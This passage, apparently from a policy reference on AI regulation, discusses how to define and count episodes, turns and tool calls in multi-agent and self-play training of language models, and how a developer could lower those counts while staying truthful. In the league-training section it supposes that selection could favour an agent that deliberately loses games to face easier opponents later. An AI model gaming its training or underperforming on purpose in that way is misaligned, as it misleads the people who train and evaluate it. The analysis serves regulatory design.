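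A developer might even claim that the game is one model call, because the model wrote both sides' moves and the counting rule suggested for turns ends a call when text that the model didn't write enters its input. The rule should treat text from a separate response as outside text, even if the same policy produced it.

The opponent also affects how long a game lasts. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), agents took fewer actions per game against very weak or very strong opponents. A developer could therefore lower its average turn count by choosing badly matched opponents, but its agents would probably improve less, since agents in that study improved most through self-play.

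### What multi-agent software counts as a step

With one agent, a step is usually one action and the environment's response to it. With several agents, a step can include an action from every agent, if they act at the same time, or only one agent's action, if they act one after another. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) presents a library of multi-agent environments that supports both conventions.

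Chess is awkward in the all-at-once form because the waiting player has to submit a dummy action. A 60-move game then has 60 steps and 120 submitted actions, half of which are dummy actions.

Terry and colleagues prove that developers can convert either form into the other. To turn an all-at-once game with N agents into a sequential one:

1. Add a slot for each agent to the game's state.
2. Let the agents act in order. Each action only fills that agent's slot, and no agent can see the slots, so going later gives no advantage.
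3. Add a final step in which the environment reads all the slots, moves to the next state with the same probabilities as in the original game, and gives out the rewards.

One step of the original game becomes N + 1 steps. If the two games have the same probability of being in each state before this round, they also have the same probabilities after it, so they match after every round. Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which players lay cards face down one by one, then reveal them together.

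For the reverse conversion, the state records whose turn it is, and the environment ignores the other agents' actions. If the rewards are partly random, the state also has to store them.

The number of steps therefore depends on the form the developer chooses. In the PettingZoo environment Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 targets. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) lists a default limit of 500 steps per episode for Pursuit's group of environments. If all eight agents act in each step, the limit allows 4,000 individual actions, and the sequential version from the proof would have 4,500 steps. The defaults for other groups range from 25 to 10,000, and a developer can change the limit in the settings.

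The two counts recommended for sub-agents, total actions and the longest chain of dependent actions, stay the same after conversion, so they are safer to declare than the software's step count. In both versions of Pursuit, the total is 4,000 actions and the longest chain is 500, because agents in the sequential version can't see each other's choices until the round ends. For the chess game, both counts are 60.

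The choice of form can still affect training in practice. In Pursuit, the targets move at random after the agents have moved but before the environment checks for captures. The all-at-once form combines everything into one reward, so it is hard to notice that part of it comes from the targets' movements. When Terry and colleagues removed that part, the agents' total reward rose by an average of 22% with one training algorithm and 16% with PPO.

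### One policy on both sides

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on three games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation over resources. One policy plays both sides, with instructions that tell it which player it is. Each turn is a complete response containing reasoning and a move. The players are rewarded only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so their rewards always add up to zero.

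The training software keeps a separate baseline b for each side of each game, which is a running average of that side's results. After a game with reward R, it calculates

b ← 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R

advantage = R − b

If the player who goes first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, the other player averages −0.4. When the first player wins, its moves get an advantage of roughly +0.6 and the loser's moves get roughly −0.6. When the first player loses, its moves get about −1.4 and the winner's get about +1.4, because the result is more surprising. A single baseline for both sides would stay near 0 and would not account for the benefit of going first, which would make the updates noisier.

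Without the separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

After training on the games, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight reasoning tests, none of which involved the games. A version trained to imitate 25,000 winning game records reached 39.7%. Two models that had already received more training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so training on very short games can improve performance on quite different tasks. But the tests consisted of set questions, so they don't show that the model could work independently for longer.

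The credit span in self-play depends on what counts as the reward. In the chess example, if the reward is the result of the game, it weights all 60 moves, with opposite signs for the two sides. If each side has a separate reward, each span is 30. A counting rule should start from the result the grader first returns, before the developer turns it into rewards for different roles. The declaration would then give a credit span of 60 outputs, 30 for each side. If a frozen copy of the model played Black, the credit span would be 30 and the causal span would remain 60.

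### Models that write their own problems

Starting from the grader's result matters more when one role's reward depends on how well another role does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model to invent programming problems and then solve them:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and proposes a new one, such as a program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program, checks that the problem is valid and records the correct output.
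3. The model attempts the problem several times, for example by predicting the output without running the program.
4. The interpreter checks the answers, and the software calculates a reward for each role.
5. The training procedure updates the model on both roles together.

A solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

proposer reward = 1 − s, if some attempts succeed and others fail

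proposer reward = 0, if all succeed or all fail

If two of eight attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.75. The reward favours problems that are hard but not impossible for the current model. Three types of problem and two roles make six combinations, and the software compares each reward with others from the same combination.

With eight attempts at one problem, the training data would contain nine records, each with one prompt and one response. A developer could declare nine one-turn episodes. But the proposal can affect whether an attempt succeeds, and the attempt's result counts toward the proposer's reward. The credit span of that result is therefore two outputs, the proposal and the attempt, which are in different records. The causal span of the proposer's reward is nine outputs, because all eight attempts contribute to it.

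If the developer started from the proposer's reward instead, the credit span would cover only one output, because separate solver rewards weight the attempts. If the developer also scored each proposal with extra attempts that it doesn't train on, those attempts would belong only to the causal span.

The same method could use much longer tasks. Suppose the policy in the running example also writes the requests for briefings. The lead agent attempts each request eight times without helpers, producing 40 outputs per attempt, and the proposer's reward depends on how many of the eight briefings pass. The proposal is still a single response, but its reward has a causal span of 1 + 8 × 40 = 321 outputs. Each briefing's grade has a credit span of 41 outputs, counting the lead's 40 and the proposal.

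*Absolute Zero* also carries text from one round to the next. The software stores every valid problem, including those that gave the proposer no reward, and later shows the proposer samples of them. As with Memento's case bank, the causal span can therefore reach back to the start, but the credit span doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on code. Its average score across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model in their comparison that had trained on human-written problems scored 1.8 percentage points lower. The mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the training problems were about code.

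*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also uses one model to write and answer tasks. It adds the two roles' training losses together before each update, so a log of the total wouldn't show how much each role contributed. The developer would need to label each record with its role.

### Self-play on software repairs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that use tools. One policy explores a codebase, works out how to run its tests, inserts a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. The same policy then tries to fix the code, given the tests it must satisfy. The policy has a command line and an editor for both tasks, so each record can contain many turns.

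The reward for inserting a bug again depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Result | Reward for inserting the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug fails the validity checks | −1 |
| All repairs succeed, or all fail | −0.8 |
| Some repairs succeed | 1 − 1.8 × s |

If two of eight repair attempts succeed, the reward is 0.55. As with *Absolute Zero*, a declaration that treated inserting and repairing a bug as separate episodes would miss the connection between them.

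A failed repair can also become the starting point for another task. The software leaves the faulty changes in the code, and the policy has to fix the result. The new task fails the independence test because an earlier output determined its starting state. The failed attempt belongs to the causal span of the new repair's reward but not to its credit span, because Wei and colleagues reward each repair for its own test results.

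The trained model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It also outperformed a model trained with the same settings on tasks people had written or selected. Training only on bugs saved from earlier rounds worked less well than continuing to create new ones, which suggests the interaction between the roles contributed to the improvement.

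*SWE-growth* (2026) starts from one model and trains two separately updated policies, one to insert bugs and one to repair them. A third model, a frozen "teacher", attempts the same repairs with a similar interaction budget. The policy that inserts bugs also learns from new bugs based on the repairer's failures in the previous round. Counting turns per policy would divide this work between two trained policies, while Wei and colleagues' design assigns similar work to one. The declaration would also have to state whether the teacher's results affect either policy's reward.

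### Shared and separate policies in Werewolves

Fu and colleagues compared shared and separate policies more directly with AgentJet, which counts turns per trained policy. They used Werewolves, a game in which three werewolves secretly kill other players at night and hide their identity from the group. The other six players are three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. A trained side earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a penalty of 0.1 if an illegal or unexpected action makes the game fail.

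In one experiment, a single model with 14 billion parameters played all three werewolves. In another, each werewolf had its own model of that size. In both, a much larger frozen model played the other six roles. For simplicity, the table assumes that each of the nine players makes ten model calls.

| | One shared policy | Three separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per trained policy | 30 | 10 |
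| Credit span of the game's result | 30 outputs | 30 outputs |
| Causal span of the game's result | 90 outputs | 90 outputs |

The turns per policy fall by two thirds, although the players do the same amount. The credit span stays the same because the result weights all the werewolves' outputs, whichever model produced them. A counting rule should therefore add up the credit span across all trained policies.

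The shared policy's win rate rose from 40.9% to 64.7%, and the separate policies' from 40.8% to 66.5%. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied behaviour, which made the werewolves harder to identify. A gap of 1.8 percentage points is weak evidence for that explanation, but the results show that a developer could split one policy into three without losing performance, and so report a third as many turns per policy.

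The count is even harder to interpret when roles are divided unevenly. When two models shared the six roles opposing the werewolves, one played the hunter and villagers and the other played the witch and seer. If each player made ten calls, one policy would have 40 turns and the other 20. In another version, the software randomly assigned half of the six roles to each model, so both would average 30 turns. After training, the random version won 37.0% of games and the fixed version won 30.5%. A table of turns per policy wouldn't show that the models in the random version had learned every role.

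### Training across a league

In league training, an agent plays against a pool of opponents that often includes its own past versions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing agent that drew 75% of its opponents from about 55 saved versions of itself and the rest from 20 fixed policies. Only one policy learned at a time, but it could race against about 75 others. A declaration that gave only the number of trained policies would omit nearly all of these opponents.

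The choice of opponent can also depend on many earlier games. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) gives each opponent a weight of

p × (1 − p)

where p is the learner's estimated win rate against that opponent over their last 32 games. The weight is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner mostly faces opponents of about its own strength. The software also leaves a 10% share for choosing uniformly from the pool.

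This rule links games that might look like separate episodes. An agent's moves in one game affect p, which affects which agents it meets in later games. The earlier games are therefore part of the causal span of later results.

Selection between learners, which the credit span leaves out, can reward behaviour over many games. Suppose a developer ranks several agents by their win rate over 32 games, in which each agent makes 30 moves per game, and continues training only the best one. The ranking covers 960 of each agent's moves, although a single game has only 30. If the games can't affect one another, this favours the same behaviour as ranking by a single game, but with less luck involved. If the games can affect one another, selection may favour an agent that gives up one game to do better in later ones, much as it favoured cooperation between steps in Krueger's population experiments.

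The opponent rule could, for example, reward deliberate losses. An agent that wins half its games against a strong opponent gives that opponent a weight of 0.25. If the agent deliberately lost all 32 games, the estimated p and the weight would both fall to about 0.03. The agent would then meet that opponent less often and could win more of its later games. The updates for each game discourage losing, but a developer who kept the agent with the best long-run win rate might favour this strategy. This example is hypothetical, but the incentive follows from combining the two rules.

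Some leagues also rank their agents. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), only the top-ranked agents can serve as opponents, and training stops when the learner no longer improves against any of them. A declaration should separately describe the rule for ranking opponents and the rule for choosing which learner survives.

### The minimum to declare

For any training with several agents or roles, a declaration must state at least:

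- how many policies took part, including frozen models and saved versions;
- which policies the developer trained, and in which roles;
- whose outcomes enter whose reward.

The table gives these entries for four of the experiments.

| Training | Policies | Trained roles | Outcomes that enter the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPIRAL* | 1 | Both players | The game's result, with opposite signs for the two players |
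| *Absolute Zero* | 1 | Proposer and solver | The solver's own answer for the solver, and the solver's success rate for the proposer |
| Werewolves, shared policy | 2, one of them frozen | Three werewolves | The werewolves' joint win or loss |
| Werewolves, separate policies | 4, one of them frozen | Three werewolves | The werewolves' joint win or loss |

An outside body can't assume a standard answer to whose outcomes count. Zhang classified 84 works on multi-agent training and related subjects by the unit that receives the reward or credit. The unit was an agent in 23 works, a role in ten, a lead agent in eight, a turn in five and a message in two. The category didn't apply to the other 36.

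Under the entry on outcomes, a developer must also count two records as one episode if the outcome of one enters the reward of the other, even if each contains only one turn. An outcome that affects only the average with which rewards are compared, as in group sampling, doesn't make them one episode.

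## Testing the definitions against a developer who wants a low count

A developer under a limit has a reason to want low counts in its declaration. Suppose it applies each definition exactly as written and reports the result truthfully, but can arrange its training however it likes and wants the finished model to be as capable as before. A definition passes this test if the developer can lower the count only by training on a shorter stretch of behaviour or accepting a clearly worse model. The test does not cover developers who omit or forge logs, which is a problem of evidence that no definition can solve.

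For the medicines briefing, the developer could start by choosing among the counts reached so far, without changing the training at all.

| Unit | Count | How the developer arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| Longest record | 1 turn | One record per model call |
| | 20 turns | One record per context window |
| | 40 turns | One record for the lead agent's whole rollout |
| Longest chain | 60 turns | Critical steps |
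| Whole rollout | 140 turns | Model calls by all agents |
| Tool calls | 1 | Executions of code that a model wrote |
| | 60 | Requests by the lead |
| | 134 at most | Points at which outside text enters a context window |
| | 160 | Requests by all agents |
| | 354 | Messages that leave the sandbox |
| | 360 | Requests by all agents and the script's searches |
| Credit span | 40 or 140 outputs | Frozen or trained helpers |
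| Causal span | 140 model calls | Everything that could affect the grade |

A developer can truthfully describe the same rollout as "one turn and 60 tool calls" or as "140 turns and 360 tool calls". A regulator can prevent this choice by picking one row, but the developer's response to that row is a harder problem.

### What it costs to lower each count

| Definition of an episode's length | Cheapest way to lower it | Cost to training | Harmless training it would catch |
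|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's label | Call each model call an episode | None | Hundreds of unrelated questions that a developer files as one episode |
| Time between software resets | Reset more often and carry notes across | Small | A heating controller that runs for a month without a restart |
| Calls in one context window | Use a smaller window and summaries | More computation, little or no loss of quality | A chatbot that answers 50 unrelated questions in one window |
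| Total model calls | Move routine steps into scripts | None for look-ups, high where each step depends on the last | 100 agents that each answer one question |
| Critical steps | Run more helpers in parallel | Little for broad searches, high for sequential work | A long game of chess |
| Credit span | Freeze the helpers | Little | 100 separate answers that share one combined mark |
| Causal span | Start partway through, from work that people wrote | High | Single-question mathematics in which earlier results decide the next problem |

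The first three definitions fail. A label is easy to change, and training software doesn't necessarily supply one that is harder to change. Fu and colleagues explain that in AgentJet, the program that runs the agent registers each episode with the server. A developer could register a new episode at every context reset, hold all four open until the grade arrives and then submit the same grade for each. The server's log would accurately show four episodes, although there had been only one briefing.

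Wu and colleagues found that shrinking the context window did little harm to an agent that used summaries. In one of their ReSum tests, a research agent with a 64,000-token window and summaries answered 48.6% of the Chinese BrowseComp questions and 40.3% of the original English ones. With 128,000 tokens and no summaries, it answered 45.7% and 42.2%. The agent with the smaller window therefore scored about three percentage points higher on the Chinese questions and two lower on the English ones, even though it was allowed fewer tool calls (80 instead of 120). These are test results for a finished model. Training with summaries took longer, but the resulting agent was at least as good.

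A developer looking for the lowest count would choose summaries over MEM1, a method that has the agent maintain an internal memory instead of keeping its full history. Wu and colleagues also trained an agent with MEM1. It scored 1.2 percentage points higher than their own agent on the English questions, but it used nearly three times as many tokens and did much worse on GAIA, at 35.7% against 48.5%. Smaller models couldn't sustain the method, and their training collapsed.

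Total model calls are harder to lower because splitting a rollout into more records doesn't change them, so the developer has to move work out of the calls. Suppose 15 of each helper's 20 calls are look-ups that the helper could have planned in advance. A single call that starts a script could replace those 15, leaving each helper with six calls and reducing the total for the briefing from 140 to 70. Operations would rise slightly, from 360 to 365, because starting each script also counts as an operation. A regulator who asked for both numbers would see that model calls had halved while operations had barely changed.

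Osogami describes how a developer can compress the work further by having an agent search for a good sequence of steps, then fine-tuning the model to carry out the whole sequence in a single step. He raises this as an objection to measuring computation, but it applies equally to counting calls in the last stage of training. Fu and colleagues report something similar in academic translation, where they used a workflow of proposing, reviewing and modifying a text to help train one model. In both cases, the long process takes place during training and the finished model needs fewer steps, so a declaration has to cover the process that produced the training examples.

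A developer can lower the number of critical steps in a different way, by dividing the work among more helpers. If the lead divided the briefing among ten helpers that made ten calls each, the longest chain would fall from 60 calls to 50, while the total stayed at 140. Twenty helpers with five calls each would bring the chain down to 45. In practice the total would probably rise, since each new helper would need extra calls to get oriented. The chain can't fall below the 40 calls that the lead makes itself unless the developer also moves some of the lead's work to helpers.

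The credit span falls from 140 outputs to 40 when the developer freezes the helpers, which Moonshot did for reasons unrelated to any declaration. To reduce it to one, the software can finish the briefing anew after each of the lead's outputs and use each final grade for a single output. The first output needs 39 further calls, the second needs 38, and so on, which adds 780 calls to the original 40. The developer would generate about 20 times as much text to train on the same 40 decisions. Using a value estimate instead takes less computation, but the quality of the training is then limited by the quality of the estimate.

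The causal span is the hardest definition for the developer to game. Smaller records, frozen helpers and fresh continuations all leave the count at 140 or raise it, because every call that shaped the grade still counts. To lower the count, the developer has to remove earlier calls from the attempt, for example by having people write half-finished briefings and training the policy to continue from them. People's time is expensive, and the policy would get no training in recovering from its own mistakes, which was the main benefit of long rollouts in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

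But the causal span also catches a lot of harmless training. A developer might train a model on single mathematics questions and choose each new question according to how the model did on earlier ones. Every earlier answer could affect the next result, so the causal span would cover the entire training run, even though the model only ever answers one question at a time. Any usable wording needs exceptions for cases like this, and a developer who wants a low count could try to make its training fit them. Osogami would set a separate limit for each type of agent, which would let a regulator allow a higher limit for a chess program than for an agent that controls physical equipment. But the developer would then have a reason to dispute which type its agent belongs to.

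### Training without the word "episode"

All these definitions assume that the developer admits to using reinforcement learning. It could also avoid that by sampling many attempts at the briefing, discarding the failures and training the model to imitate the successes. Developers usually call this rejection fine-tuning or filtered imitation, and class it as supervised learning, in which a model learns to copy examples. The declaration could then state that the training involved no rewards, advantages or episodes.

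A few lines of mathematics show that the first update is the same as in basic reinforcement learning. Let τ be a rollout, P(τ) the probability that the current policy produces it and r(τ) its reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The policy's average reward is

J = Σ P(τ) × r(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases J. Because ∇P(τ) equals P(τ) × ∇ log P(τ), that direction is

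∇J = Σ P(τ) × r(τ) × ∇ log P(τ)

Nobody can sum over all possible rollouts, so the developer samples N of them from the policy and takes the average:

(1/N) × Σ r(τ_i) × ∇ log P(τ_i)

Every failure has a reward of 0 and drops out. If K attempts succeeded, what remains is

(1/N) × Σ over the K successes ( ∇ log P(τ_i) )

Imitation makes the successful examples more probable, and its update is

(1/K) × Σ over the K successes ( ∇ log P(τ_i) )

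The two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size, by a factor of N/K. With two successes (K) in eight attempts (N), the imitation update is four times as large, so a developer who divides its step size by four gets an identical update.

The update for a rollout is the sum of the updates for its outputs, so imitating a successful briefing reinforces every output that the developer includes in the example, just as a reward of 1 would. The credit span is 40 outputs if the example contains only the lead's work and 140 if it also contains the helpers' work. The grade affects training through the decision to keep the example instead of through an advantage.

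The equality is exact when the attempts come from the current policy, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the developer takes one step before sampling again. A developer who runs 100 rounds of sampling, filtering and taking one step has therefore performed 100 steps of reinforcement learning. If the developer takes many steps on each batch, the later steps imitate attempts from a slightly older policy, so they are related to the reinforcement-learning update but drift away from it.

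A developer can easily get around the condition on rewards. If a grader scores attempts between 0 and 1 and the developer trains only on those above 0.7, the update is the same as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for attempts above 0.7 and 0 for those below.

Group sampling also discourages failures, which filtered imitation ignores. This difference mainly affects the precision of the update. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the terms it adds cancel over many samples, for the same reason that a bonus for a good starting state cancels. A developer that ignores failures therefore needs more samples to get an equally reliable update, which is a modest disadvantage if it can then declare no episodes.

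Published research already uses language that allows this. Wu and colleagues began reinforcement learning with agents that had learned tool use through rejection fine-tuning, and described them as a starting point "without prior RL experience". That is normal usage in the field. Whether the earlier stage amounted to reinforcement learning depends on whose attempts the examples came from. If they came from another model, the derivation doesn't apply, but the new model still learns to reproduce long sequences of behaviour that someone selected for their results.

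Continuous training can also be described without the word "episode". Fu and colleagues mention OpenClaw-RL, a system that treats every interaction with an agent as a live training signal and keeps updating the policy. Its developer might see no natural point where one episode ends and the next begins.

A definition must therefore depend on how the developer uses a result. If a result determines whether an output enters training, how often it appears or how strongly the update reinforces it, the count should include the outputs that were evaluated to produce that result. This covers rewards, filters, duplicate copies of the best attempts and methods that train on pairs of better and worse attempts. The count must also include attempts by other models. Otherwise, the developer could train one model on long tasks and have a second imitate its successes without counting the first model's attempts.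 The definition can exclude training a model to copy examples that people wrote, since no model produced the behaviour being selected.

### Rules that have faced the same problem

Lawmakers and treaty negotiators have long had to count things that the other side can divide, delay or move. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 might deposit $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon to avoid a report. Under *Aggregation*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

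Two details of the regulation suit AI training. It treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, so a customer gains nothing by visiting several of them. A developer should likewise gain nothing by running helpers on separate servers. The regulation also counts deposits made at night or over a weekend towards the next business day, so a pause in business doesn't leave them uncounted. If a rollout stops overnight and resumes under a newer version of the policy, the parts before and after the pause should likewise be counted together.

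Because the rule is so simple, it misses a $9,000 transaction on Monday followed by another on Tuesday. It also doesn't add deposits to withdrawals, or deposits at one bank to deposits at another, and it doesn't apply if the bank doesn't know the transactions are connected. The knowledge requirement is fair to a bank clerk who can't identify every customer's associates. But a developer runs its own training software, so a regulator could reasonably drop that requirement and expect the developer to know which records belong together.

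Congress covered the remaining cases in 1986 by banning splitting (govinfo, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). Nobody may structure a transaction, or help to structure one, with one or more financial institutions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) places its own version of the ban directly after the aggregation rule. The ban covers deposits made on different days and at different banks, but whether the same two deposits are lawful or criminal depends on why the customer made them, which a prosecutor has to prove.

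European merger law has a fixed rule that needs no evidence of purpose. The EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) requires companies to notify the European Commission of large mergers before carrying them out. The main test is met when the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have an EU turnover above €250 million. When a company buys part of another, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. A buyer could therefore acquire a business with an EU turnover of €270 million in three pieces of €90 million each, and none of the deals would reach the €250 million threshold.

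Article 5(2) prevents this by treating all such deals between the same parties within two years as a single merger, dated to the last deal. The third purchase brings the EU turnover to €270 million, so the parties have to notify all three together. According to Global Legal Post's *European Union*, a legal guide, the aim is to stop companies from escaping review by splitting their transactions.

The two-year rule wrongly joins two unrelated purchases that fall within the period and misses a planned second purchase after 25 months. The equivalent rule for training would treat all records on the same task within a month as one episode. It would be very easy to check, but it would merge eight independent attempts at the same briefing and miss a notes file that the agent kept for longer than a month.

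EU practice also has a more flexible test. According to Global Legal Post, several steps can form a single merger if they depend on one another and the same company ends up in control. The strongest sign of dependence is a contract that makes each step conditional on the others, though an economic assessment can also establish the link. This test resembles the causal span, which joins records when one could affect the result of another, however much time lies between them.

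New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows what happens when inspectors can't see what they need to count. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Under Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, missiles were counted by the number of re-entry vehicles actually mounted on them, each carrying a warhead, while every deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

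Kristensen (2010), who analysed the agreement for the Federation of American Scientists, called this a "fake" counting rule. Each bomber could carry about 6 to 20 weapons, and he estimated that the rule would leave out about 1,310 warheads on the forces of the time, 450 of them American and 860 Russian. Each side could use the room this left under the limit to put more warheads on missiles. American officials said that they had wanted to count the bombers' real weapons but that Russia had refused inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The negotiators therefore accepted a less accurate count that both sides could check.

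Counting the real weapons also had a weakness. Under the earlier Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted bomber weapons that were on the aircraft or in storage at their bases. Kristensen reports that it then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage. The weapons still existed but were no longer counted. A developer who copies the medicines database into the sandbox, so that the script's searches no longer leave the sandbox, would likewise remove those searches from the count while still running them.

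Kristensen also asked why negotiators who had to pick an arbitrary figure chose 1 and not the 10 used in the START I treaty of 1991. His question suggests a useful rule for declarations, which is to count a helper's cap when an outside body can't see how many calls the helper made, perhaps because it ran on another company's servers. If each of the five helpers had a cap of 40 calls, the briefing would count as 240 calls instead of the true 140. The developer could lower the count by obtaining records of the helpers' calls, so it would have a reason to choose helpers whose work it can document.

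The crude bomber count was only one part of New START. The two sides also inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before the treaty expired in February 2026, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). A crude count does less damage when its recipients also get detailed data and can visit the site.

### Fixed rules and purpose-based standards

The best argument for a fixed rule is that two inspectors with the same records get the same number. The developer can calculate it before training starts, and the public can compare companies. The regulator doesn't have to prove what anyone intended.

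Intent would be unusually hard to prove here. A customer who makes a dozen deposits of $9,900 will struggle to find an innocent explanation, but nearly every method that lowers a training count has a good engineering reason behind it. Wu and colleagues used summaries because the context window was filling up. Moonshot froze its helpers because a single grade revealed little about each of them, and ran them in parallel because it was faster. A developer who copied all three methods to stay under a limit could truthfully give the same reasons. A ban that depended on purpose would catch that developer only if someone had written down the aim of staying under the limit.

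The best argument for a purpose-based standard is that a fixed list won't cover the next training method. A regulator who defined an episode by its context window would have missed every system that continues from summaries, and one who defined it by its reward would have missed filtered imitation. Developers can also stay just under a fixed limit, as with the agent that takes 90 actions under a cap of 100. A purpose-based standard lets the regulator ask whether the training was of the kind it was worried about, which also protects the chess program and the heating controller.

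On balance, fixed rules should produce the numbers, because declarations that depend on judgement can't be compared with each other. A standard should cover what the rules miss, but it should be based on effects rather than purposes. It would cover any arrangement that lowered a count while a result still reinforced the same stretch of behaviour. The EU's interdependence test already works like this, since it depends on how the steps are related rather than why the companies divided them. Evidence of purpose could still matter when a court sets a penalty.

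An effects test leaves honest developers less certain how to count their training. New START offers a possible remedy, since it let either side go to a joint commission if it believed a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging. A similar body could decide how to count each new training method and publish its decisions, so that developers would have a fixed rule to follow.

### Draft wording

The following wording is this reference's own.

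1. An episode consists of every model call that could affect a given result, if the developer uses that result to decide whether, how often or how strongly to train a model on any model's outputs. The calls belong to one episode however many records, context windows, agents, model versions or resets they are spread across. If one attempt's result enters another attempt's reward, except through an average used for comparison, both attempts belong to the same episode. Two kinds of influence do not count: influence that passes only through changes to a model's parameters, and influence only on which existing task comes next. The developer must state the number of calls in the episode, the longest chain in which each call could respond to the one before, and the number of outputs whose training depended on the result.

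2. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of writing by one model. It ends when the model stops, or when anything that the model did not write in that stretch enters its input. The developer must count the turns of every model in the episode, whether or not it trained that model.

3. A tool call is one operation that software, a person or another model carries out in response to a model's output, whether the operation is real or simulated and whether or not it succeeds. If a model writes a program, each request that the program sends to other software is a separate tool call. The developer must also state how many times results entered a model's input.

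If the developer can't show how many turns or tool calls a component made, it must use the component's cap.

Under this wording, the briefing is one episode of 140 model calls, and its longest chain is 60 calls. The grade was used in training on 40 outputs if the developer froze the helpers, and on all 140 if it trained them. The episode has 140 turns and 360 tool calls, and tool results entered a model's input at most 134 times. These figures stay the same if the developer stores each call separately, registers a new episode at every reset or trains by imitating the successful briefings.

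The most serious weakness is the exception for influence through a model's parameters. The exception is needed because every update would otherwise connect all later attempts to all earlier ones, making the whole training run one episode. But it lets a developer train a separate model to predict a briefing's final grade from its first ten calls, then stop every new attempt after ten calls and use the prediction as the result. The attempts used to train the predictor ran to the end, but they influence the policy only through the predictor's parameters, so an episode counts as ten lead calls plus the calls of any helpers started by then. The drawbacks for the developer are errors in the prediction and a policy that gets no practice at finishing the job. A separate entry for learned graders, with the length of the attempts they learned from, would reveal the arrangement but wouldn't change the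 count.

The exception for the choice of task protects the mathematics developer, but it may also protect a league in which earlier games determine later opponents. A developer with hundreds of linked games would argue that an opponent is part of the task, which is debatable.

The number of tool calls is easier to reduce, because a developer can combine many requests into one. The briefing's script sends 200 requests to the medicines database, one for each medicine. If the developer gave the database a function that accepts a list, the script could send a single request for all 200, and the total would fall from 360 tool calls to 161. The agent would receive the same information, and its training would be no worse. Counting the items in each request would fix this example, but a request to "update all prices" has no list to count.

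Finally, a turn has no maximum size. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens before it acts has taken one turn, and so has a model that replies with a single word. The number of turns correctly measures how often each model could react, but not how much planning went into the action. The developer could also declare the number of tokens in the longest turn with almost no extra work, since its software already records token counts.

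## Recomputing the counts from training records

A declared count has limited use unless an inspector can recompute it independently. The draft wording helps because it refers to model calls and results, which training software can log. Counting them is easy, but establishing that the log is accurate and covers all of the training is harder.

### What an inspector would need

To recount the medicines briefing, an inspector would need six kinds of record:

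- the exact tokens in every model call, with a label for what produced each stretch of text
- every reward, with the outputs whose updates it weighted
- identifiers that join calls from the same rollout and link each helper to the call that started it
- context resets, and the text or files that carried over
- updates, with the rollouts that entered each one and the model version before and after
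- operations that tools and scripts carried out

Some of these are already in the training data, meaning the files that the software reads when it updates the model.

| Count | Training data alone | Other records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turns by trained models | Enough for rollouts that entered an update | Discarded rollouts |
| Turns by all models | Not enough | Server logs for frozen helpers and outside models |
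| Credit span | Enough if it includes rollout identifiers and separate rewards | None |
| Longest chain | Not enough | Which results each call had to wait for |
| Causal span | Not enough | Resets, shared files, stored memories, earlier attempts |
| Tool calls | Not enough | Logs of each operation, including those inside scripts |

For example, if the developer froze the briefing's helpers, an inspector could get the lead's 40 turns and the credit span of 40 outputs from the training data, but not the helpers' 100 calls or the script's 200 searches.

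In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training software that already keeps most of these records. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of one lead agent and up to eight specialists, all sharing one policy. Every request to the model carries one identifier for the rollout and another for the agent. The server stores the exact tokens, the probability the policy gave each one, a mask showing which tokens the policy generated, and the response that received each reward. The developer needs all of this for training, so keeping it for an inspector would add little work.

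The log should store each reward separately, because rewards can cover different parts of a rollout. In Avalon-M1's training, as in FoldGRPO, some penalties apply to a single turn, such as one with a badly formed tool request, while the main reward covers the whole rollout.

When an Avalon-M1 agent's context fills up and resets, the software summarises the older text but keeps up to 32,768 of the latest tokens word for word. The same turns can therefore appear in two context windows, and an inspector who added up the turns in each window would count them twice.

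### Fixing and sampling the records

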